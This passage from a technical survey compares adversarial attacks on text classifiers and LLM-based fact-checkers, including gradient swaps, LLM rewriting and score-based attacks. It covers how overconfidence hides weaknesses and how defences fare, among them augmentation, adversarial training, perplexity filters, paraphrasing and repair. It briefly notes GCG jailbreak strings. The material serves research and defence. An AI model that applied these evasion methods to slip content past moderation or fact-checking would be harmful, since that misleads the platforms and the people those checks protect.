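GBDA came last in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, even though it had the most access to the models. This is fairly strong evidence that one-for-one swaps are a handicap when the result must be a fluent paraphrase. It is weaker evidence about how well gradients guide the search, because the success rates don't separate questions that failed to mislead the model from those the filter rejected. GBDA may have found many questions that misled the models but that the filter rejected.

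When Zinkovich and colleagues compared the filter with their own judgments of 310 pairs, about a third of the rewrites it accepted were not valid paraphrases. The filter relies on Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the texts for two of the attacks, and a model may be more likely to accept its own wording. These percentages also cannot be carried over to text classifiers, because a smaller overlap in a picture is a matter of degree.

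The attacks often succeeded on different questions. For one model on ReasonSeg, the best single attack succeeded on 40.8% of questions, while at least one of the four succeeded on 68.7%. An evaluation with only one of these attacks would have missed many of the failures.

### Baselines that use scores

Papers on rewriting usually compare their attacks with TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, CLARE, TextBugger or DeepWordBug. In the form these papers use, all five choose their edits using the classifier's scores, without calculating gradients. Beating them therefore does not show how an attack would compare with HotFlip or GBDA, which use gradients. Work on defences also relies on such baselines. For example, Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, evaluate a detector of adversarial text on TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug.

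Bethany and colleagues report one of the widest gaps. Their rewriting attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against three modern fact-checking systems, while CLARE, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug reached at most 3.90%. These four attacks need scores, but the fact-checkers return only a verdict, so the researchers ran the attacks on a substitute, a RoBERTa model trained to label political statements, and then tested the results on the real systems.

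The LLM rewriter and the word-level attacks differed in more than their editing method. The rewriter tested its texts on the target system, while the word-level attacks relied on weaknesses in RoBERTa also existing in that system, which looks up evidence on the web. All the attacks were limited to ten queries, but TextFooler normally uses one query per word just to decide where to begin, and the average claim was 103 characters long, or perhaps 17 words.

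Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "structurally asymmetric", but argue that rewriting explains most of the gap because the version of their attack with a fixed instruction also did much better than the word-level attacks. However, that version also queried the real system and kept whatever worked. It can therefore show how much revising the instruction contributes, but it can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of direct access to the system.

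Two further tests would separate them. The rewriter could attack the RoBERTa substitute and submit only its final text to the fact-checker, or a word-level attack designed for label-only access could query the fact-checker directly. A gradient attack was also possible, since GBDA can adjust its scores on a substitute and then submit the resulting texts to a victim that returns only labels.

The paper excludes several newer attacks on the grounds that they target jailbreaking and need thousands of steps. This reasonably describes GCG, which uses gradients to find strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests. But the paper also excludes PromptAttack, which targets classification, checks similarity and makes only nine attempts. The 3.90% figure is therefore not evidence that gradient attacks are weak, and is only partial evidence that rewriting is strong.

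### When extreme confidence hides weaknesses

Attacks guided by scores or gradients can fail because the victim classifier's scores or gradients don't indicate which edits to make. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by dividing a trained classifier's raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. This third use of temperature involves no sampling. The order of the scores stays the same, so the classifier gives every text the same label as before.

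Suppose the raw score for "positive" is 4 points above the score for "negative", and deleting a word reduces the lead to 3. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.982 to 0.953, and TextFooler uses this drop to identify the word as important. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30, and both probabilities differ from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores both as exactly 1. TextFooler then cannot identify the important words, and the gradient of the usual loss is practically zero.

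The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on altered film reviews. Its accuracy on the original reviews was 88.96% in all three conditions.

| Attack | Ordinary confidence | Extremely low confidence | Extremely high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 21.0% | 54.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 25.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |

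The overconfident classifier made the same mistakes as the original on any given text, but accuracy under TextFooler tripled because the attack failed to find many of the reviews that would have misled the classifier. When Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence before the attack, most of the apparent gain disappeared.

The same distortion can arise without any attempt to mislead an attacker. One training technique, which rescales gradients, raised DeBERTa's average confidence above 99.9% and its accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 47%.

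An attacker with the raw scores can avoid the problem by measuring how far one label's score exceeds another's, as GBDA's objective does. The distortion has no effect on a rewriter that sees only labels, such as StaDec, because it does not change the labels. On an overconfident classifier, a label-only rewriter could therefore easily beat TextFooler without being any better at finding weaknesses in an ordinary classifier.

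### A fair comparison

The rules for reporting sampled attacks, such as equal numbers of attempts and settings chosen on separate texts, apply here too. A comparison of gradient attacks with rewriting should also follow these:

- Run every attack on the same victim classifiers and the same correctly classified texts.
- Match the access. Test each attack directly on the victim where it can run, and also through the same substitute classifier. Report results with gradients, scores and labels separately.
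- Compare the attacks under two sets of rules. If both may only swap tokens, the results show which search is better. If each may make any change that keeps the true label, they show which attack is more dangerous.
- Have people label the final texts without knowing which attack produced them, and count only valid successes. Report separately how many texts failed to mislead the victim and how many had a new or unclear label.
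- Count queries, gradient calculations, calls to other models, time and money. Plot valid successes against each, because one attack may lead with ten queries and another with a thousand.
- Add unguided baselines, such as random swaps and plain paraphrases.
- Check the victim's confidence. Repeat the score-based and gradient attacks at several temperatures, or let them use the raw scores.
- Publish the results for each text, so that readers can see where the attacks overlap.

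Comparing success rates alone can make one attack seem unnecessary even when it finds weaknesses the other misses. Suppose that, out of 200 reviews, both attacks achieve a valid success on 40, only the gradient attack does so on another 25, and only the rewriter does so on another 35. The rewriter's success rate is slightly higher, at 37.5% compared with 32.5%, but together the attacks succeed on 100 reviews. The classifier is therefore vulnerable on at least half of the set, and using only one attack would miss some of those reviews.

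## Using rewritten text to train and defend classifiers

Rewrites that expose a classifier's mistakes can also help correct them. Developers can add the rewrites to the training data. Alternatively, they can leave the classifier unchanged and screen or reword each incoming text before classifying it.

A rewrite that preserves meaning keeps its old label in the training data. For example, training on "I walked out of the cinema happy" as a positive review can teach the classifier that walking out is not always a complaint. A counterfactual text is added with its new label. Including "I left the cinema unhappy" as a negative review beside the positive original can teach the classifier that this particular change matters.

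### When rewrites carry the wrong label

Suppose a developer has a language model rewrite each of 10,000 clean reviews, then trains a classifier on both the originals and the rewrites, giving each rewrite the label of its original. If 30% of the rewrites changed the review's opinion, 3,000 of the 20,000 training labels (15%) are wrong.

Errors like these do more damage than the same number of random ones because they all push the classifier toward the same mistake. Suppose "unhappy" appears in 500 of the clean reviews, 450 of them negative, and the rewriter adds it to 1,000 positive reviews that keep their old label. Leaving aside rewrites of the first 500, the word now appears in 1,050 reviews labeled positive and 450 labeled negative, so the classifier learns to treat "unhappy" as a sign of a positive review. Chen and colleagues found that training on synonym swaps made BERT miss more antonyms,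 and training on antonyms that keep the old label would presumably make this worse.

An evaluation will hide the damage if its test set also contains rewrites that express a new opinion but keep the old label, because a classifier that has learned to ignore changes of opinion will score higher on them.

The opposite mistake is to give a new label to a rewrite that still has the old meaning. In *Truth or Twist*, people assigned the new label to only 42% of one model's counterfactual film reviews. If a dataset were half originals and half rewrites like these, up to 29% of its labels would be wrong.

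### Training on counterfactual texts

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) avoided most labelling errors by having people do the rewriting. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per text to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. They then read every revised review and rejected about 2%.

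The table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and ignores word order.

| Training reviews | SVM: original | SVM: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

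With the same number of training reviews, using counterfactuals raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by nine points and lowered it on originals by about two. The SVM gained far more because it had relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror", which were associated with good or bad reviews but didn't express an opinion. The workers who revised the reviews had no reason to change these words, so they appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer helped predict the label.

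Part of the gain on revised reviews may come from the model learning how these workers edit, because the revised test reviews came from the same project and a BERT model could tell revised reviews from originals 77% of the time. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. Training on the mixed set instead of 3,400 originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

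The benefit did not extend to every task. Kaushik and colleagues also collected counterfactuals for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the resulting 8,300 sentence pairs and tested it on pairs from other kinds of writing. It did better than RoBERTa trained only on the 1,700 pairs that the workers had started from, but no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

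One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on this test after counterfactual training than after training on the 1,700 starting pairs alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers often used negation to create contradictions, which strengthened an association between the two already present in the data. The counterfactual set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set. They see no obvious reason to pay for edits if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one.

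### Why minimal edits can teach too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the mixed results with a simple model. Suppose a genuine clue to the label has an average value of $\mu$ in positive texts and $-\mu$ in negative ones. If an editor turns a positive text into a negative one but doesn't touch this clue, the new negative text still has an average value of $\mu$. Across originals and counterfactuals, the average product of the clue and the label (+1 or −1) is

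$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0.$$

When editors reverse a review's label but leave a clue unchanged, the clue appears with both labels and looks useless, even if it is genuine. Counterfactuals removed the SVM's reliance on "horror" this way, but the same effect applies to every clue the editors leave alone. If they always reverse a review by changing "happy" to "unhappy", the classifier may learn to ignore complaints about the plot.

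For a linear classifier under simplified assumptions, Joshi and He calculate when counterfactuals do more harm than good. If $s$ is the share of the genuine clues' total squared strength that belongs to the clues the editors change, training with counterfactuals gives a larger error than ordinary training when

$$s < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

They then looked for this effect in the sentence pairs from Kaushik and colleagues. They sorted the edits by type, trained RoBERTa on one type at a time and tested it on the others. Every training set had 1,400 pairs.

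| Edits in the training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: quantities changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pairs) | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with inserted words raised accuracy on that type of edit by 4 points but lowered it by 14 points on changes to negation. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest category, transferred best to other types of edit. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on sentences from other sources.

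The effect was weaker on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, where counterfactuals made up only 683 of 9,427 training examples. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. The many ordinary examples probably kept the other clues useful.

This suggests asking a rewriter for varied counterfactuals, not just the smallest possible edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes. The resulting texts improved sentiment classifiers on both the original kind of review and other kinds, and in some settings worked better than counterfactuals written by people.

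### Counterfactuals when examples are scarce

Counterfactuals seem to be most useful when there is very little other data. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* uses them in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". GPT-4o writes a counterfactual for each training text, and the method keeps it only if it changes the teacher's prediction. The student learns from the labels and from the teacher's probabilities.

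In theory, the method works because texts near the teacher's decision boundary are the most informative. In a simple linear model, a text's contribution to locating the boundary is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for one of the two labels. This is 0.25 for a text on the boundary and about 0.02 for one that the teacher labels with 98% confidence. The boundary also lies between a text and its counterfactual, so a student that matches the teacher on both must place its own boundary between them too.

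The table compares students trained on the same total number of texts. In the mixed sets, half of the texts are counterfactuals.

| Task | 8 originals | 8 mixed | 512 originals | 512 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 71.4% | 83.5% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 61.7% | 71.9% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 67.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 69.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

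Counterfactuals raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points with eight texts, but changed it by at most two points in either direction with 512. The gains shrank considerably when the student learned only from the labels, so much of the benefit came from the teacher's probabilities.

These results measure ordinary accuracy, and the method could pass the teacher's vulnerabilities to attack on to the student. Like iFlip, it can accept a text that misleads the teacher without changing the true label, and the student then learns the teacher's mistake.

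### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a classifier and add the resulting texts, with their correct labels, to its training data. This usually helps against the same attack, but a real attacker may use a different one.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether the benefit carries over to attacks by people. They used ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote to mislead language models. The workers wrote the pairs in three rounds, and each new round gave them a newly trained, stronger model to attack.

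Sinha and colleagues started with a BERT model trained on ordinary pairs and the human attacks from round 1. They added artificial attacks based on round 1 to its training data and tested the result on all three rounds. Some of these attacks came from TextFooler, and others came from T5, an older Google language model they had trained to imitate the human attacks. In the "steered" version, a small classifier also nudged T5 towards words that fitted the intended label. The researchers checked the labels of 100 texts from each source.

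| Added training texts | Labels correct | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Imitated attacks | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitated attacks | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on TextFooler's texts cut accuracy on round 1 by 20 points and hardly changed it on round 3. Training on imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Imitating ordinary sentence pairs brought little or no gain on those rounds, so the human attacks must have helped. About 1,000 human attacks were enough to improve results on later rounds. Even the best accuracies are modest, because guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time.

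The label checks complicate the argument about wrong labels. Only 39% of the plain imitations had the correct label, yet they helped, while TextFooler's texts were correctly labeled more often and did harm. Sinha and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. TextFooler's errors may be more systematic, since they all come from swapping words and keeping the old label. The imitations may also have exposed BERT to the subjects and phrasing that human attackers use. Sinha and colleagues still regard reducing wrong labels within the same method as a useful goal.

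A high attack success rate did not predict usefulness either. Among correctly labeled texts, those from TextFooler misled the models 94% to 98% of the time, more than those from any other source.

On a second task, hate speech detection, training on the imitations worked well only against the round of human attacks they copied. It raised the classifier's score from 0.76 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best gains on the two later rounds were 0.02, about the standard error. Sinha and colleagues also report lower accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs after training on imitated attacks, and warn that the new classifiers could be weaker against other kinds of attack.

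### When gradient-based training collapses

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) compares two kinds of adversarial training for toxicity classifiers. The first adds finished attack texts to the training data, one for every three clean texts. The second, the fast gradient method (FGM), changes the embeddings instead of creating new text. At each training step, it shifts them to raise the loss, much as FGSM does, and trains the classifier to give the correct label anyway.

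The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa models trained on Jigsaw, a set of comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. The attack used gradients to choose replacement words. All the test texts had misled the original classifiers, so accuracy without a defence was close to zero.

| Classifier and data | FGM: clean | FGM: attacked | Added texts: clean | Added texts: attacked |
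|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 95.0% | 42.7% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 69.0% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 83.2% | 35.0% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.9% | 38.7% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

The FGM figures come from each classifier's best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). On Jigsaw, training for longer sharply reduced accuracy on attacked texts. BERT's accuracy fell from 42.7% after the third epoch to 10.9% after the fourth, and RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after the first to 12.4% after the second. Neither had recovered more than part of the loss by the tenth epoch. On ToxiGen, BERT stayed between 31% and 35%, while RoBERTa generally improved until the ninth epoch.

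Accuracy on clean comments stayed at 93% or above throughout the collapse, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed it. Clean accuracy is especially uninformative here because only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic. A program that labeled every comment harmless would score 92.1%, higher than either Jigsaw classifier scored after training on added attack texts.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trace the collapse to the Jigsaw classifiers' heavy dependence on a single attention head, one of the 144 components in each model that pass information between words. They argue that FGM increased this dependence. Switching off the two heads that the attack exploited most, with no retraining, restored accuracy on attacked Jigsaw texts to 66% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. On ToxiGen, where the classifiers relied on more heads,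 this restored only about 29%, and adding attack texts worked better.

### Looking for suspicious text

A defence can also act when the classifier is in use. The simplest approach is to reject any text that looks unnatural. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th of the text's $n$ tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Random strings and forced word swaps tend to score high, but fluent rewrites do not.

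Sultana and colleagues set such a filter to wrongly flag 1% of unaltered texts. Depending on the task and model, it missed 91% to 100% of the successful texts from DyDec, their attack with tailored instructions. A version that checks a text in short stretches missed at least 97.8%. For comparison, a filter that flagged 1% of all texts at random would miss 99%.

Even the best of these results would have little practical use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks. A filter that misses 91% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages would catch nine attacks and flag 99 legitimate messages, so only one in 12 flagged messages would be an attack.

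Asking a language model whether a text was adversarial worked even less well. In every test, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B flagged a larger share of the unaltered texts (6% to 31%) than of the DyDec texts (at most 5%).

### Rewording every input

A paraphrasing defence rewords each text before classifying it, to try to remove whatever misled the classifier. When Sultana and colleagues tried this on DyDec texts that had fooled the classifier, paraphrasing restored the original label for at most 25% of them. For StaDec, their simpler attack, the highest figure was 40%, but that was about ten of 25 text messages.

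Paraphrasing did best on spam and worst on hate speech, where it restored the original label for no more than 4% of texts from either attack. Language models tend to soften hostile text, which weakens the defence here by removing the evidence that the classifier needs. This softening could also hide hostility in comments that nobody has tried to disguise. Some of the attack texts may have stopped being hateful before they were paraphrased, in which case the classifier would be right to keep the new label.

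Bethany and colleagues designed a more specific defence after studying their own attack on fact-checkers. Successful rewrites were longer and more complicated than the original claims, so they had GPT-4o simplify each text, with instructions to keep the exact meaning and remove ambiguous qualifiers. (Perplexity in this table is the commercial fact-checker, not the measure.)

| Fact-checker | Attack success | After simplification |
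|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Simplification cut the success rate by 40% to 65%. It helped least with ClaimBuster, whose search for evidence depends on matching words, because simplified text may not use the same words as the evidence.

Removing qualifiers is risky, however. If an attacker has made a false claim true by adding "reportedly", the simplifier may delete the word and restore the false version. This then counts as a successful defence, although the fact-checker was right about the altered claim. The simplifier could also make a careful writer's true statement false. Measuring its effect on unaltered claims, especially hedged ones, would show how serious this problem is.

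### Repairing the text

*Large Language Model Sentinel* presents LLAMOS, a defence in which a language model tries to undo an attack. The model is instructed to leave natural texts alone and to change altered ones as little as possible so that they receive the correct label. When PromptAttack used its nine edits without worked examples, LLAMOS lowered the attack's average success rate on GPT-3.5 from 42.25% to 13.22%. The attack was strongest on film reviews when it used worked examples, and there LLAMOS lowered the rate only from 75% to 49%.

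The repair model initially missed some obvious tricks, such as a sad face at the end of a favourable review. When the researchers told it what to look for, accuracy on texts with added characters rose from 89% to 98%, and from 66% to 92% when the attack had used worked examples. Defenders can give such hints only for attacks they already know about.

Repairing the text also requires guessing what the writer originally meant. In one example, the attack added "not" before "a charming and often affecting journey", along with a meaningless handle. LLAMOS removed the handle but kept "not", and the classifier labelled the text negative. The paper treats this as a failure, but a reader would agree with the classifier. Deleting "not" would have raised the defence's score, but it would also reverse the meaning of the same sentence if someone had written it sincerely.

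### Attackers who know about the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker did not know about the defence. Sultana et al. and Bethany et al. report results for rewrites designed to mislead the undefended system. Furniturewala and Zubiaga reused attacks made against the original classifiers. ANLI's crowd workers adapted to a new model in each round but never attacked the classifiers that Sinha et al. trained.

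*Large Language Model Sentinel* comes closest to an adaptive test. Over five rounds on one set of texts, an attacking model altered the texts that the paper's defense, LLAMOS, had repaired, and LLAMOS repaired them again.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after repair | 96.1% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy after the next attack | 56.3% | 43.5% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 28.1% |

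The upper row is more relevant to a deployed system, which would repair every text before classifying it. Its results suggest that LLAMOS can withstand repeated attacks of this kind. But the attacker's instructions did not mention the repair step or the need for changes that would survive it, and the two models sometimes repeated the same pair of sentences in a loop. A harder test would use an attacker that chooses among many rewrites based on the label each receives after repair.

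An attacker can adapt to a defence without knowing how it works. If a platform simplifies each message before classifying it, the label it returns reflects both steps. An attack that uses only these labels as feedback will therefore keep rewriting the message until a version gets past both.

Tests on saved rewrites can greatly understate how often an attacker would succeed against a defended classifier. Suppose each rewrite of a claim has a 20% chance of misleading a fact-checker, and a defence that simplifies the text spoils 65% of the rewrites that would have worked. Without the defence, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. A test that applies the defence only to the saved successes gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker instead makes all ten attempts against the defended system, each has a 7% chance of working, and the attack succeeds 52%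 of the time.

Researchers could test a defence by repeating the original attack with the defence switched on and the same query budget. They would also need people to check the true labels of the resulting texts, and a set of unaltered texts to measure how many the defence misclassifies.
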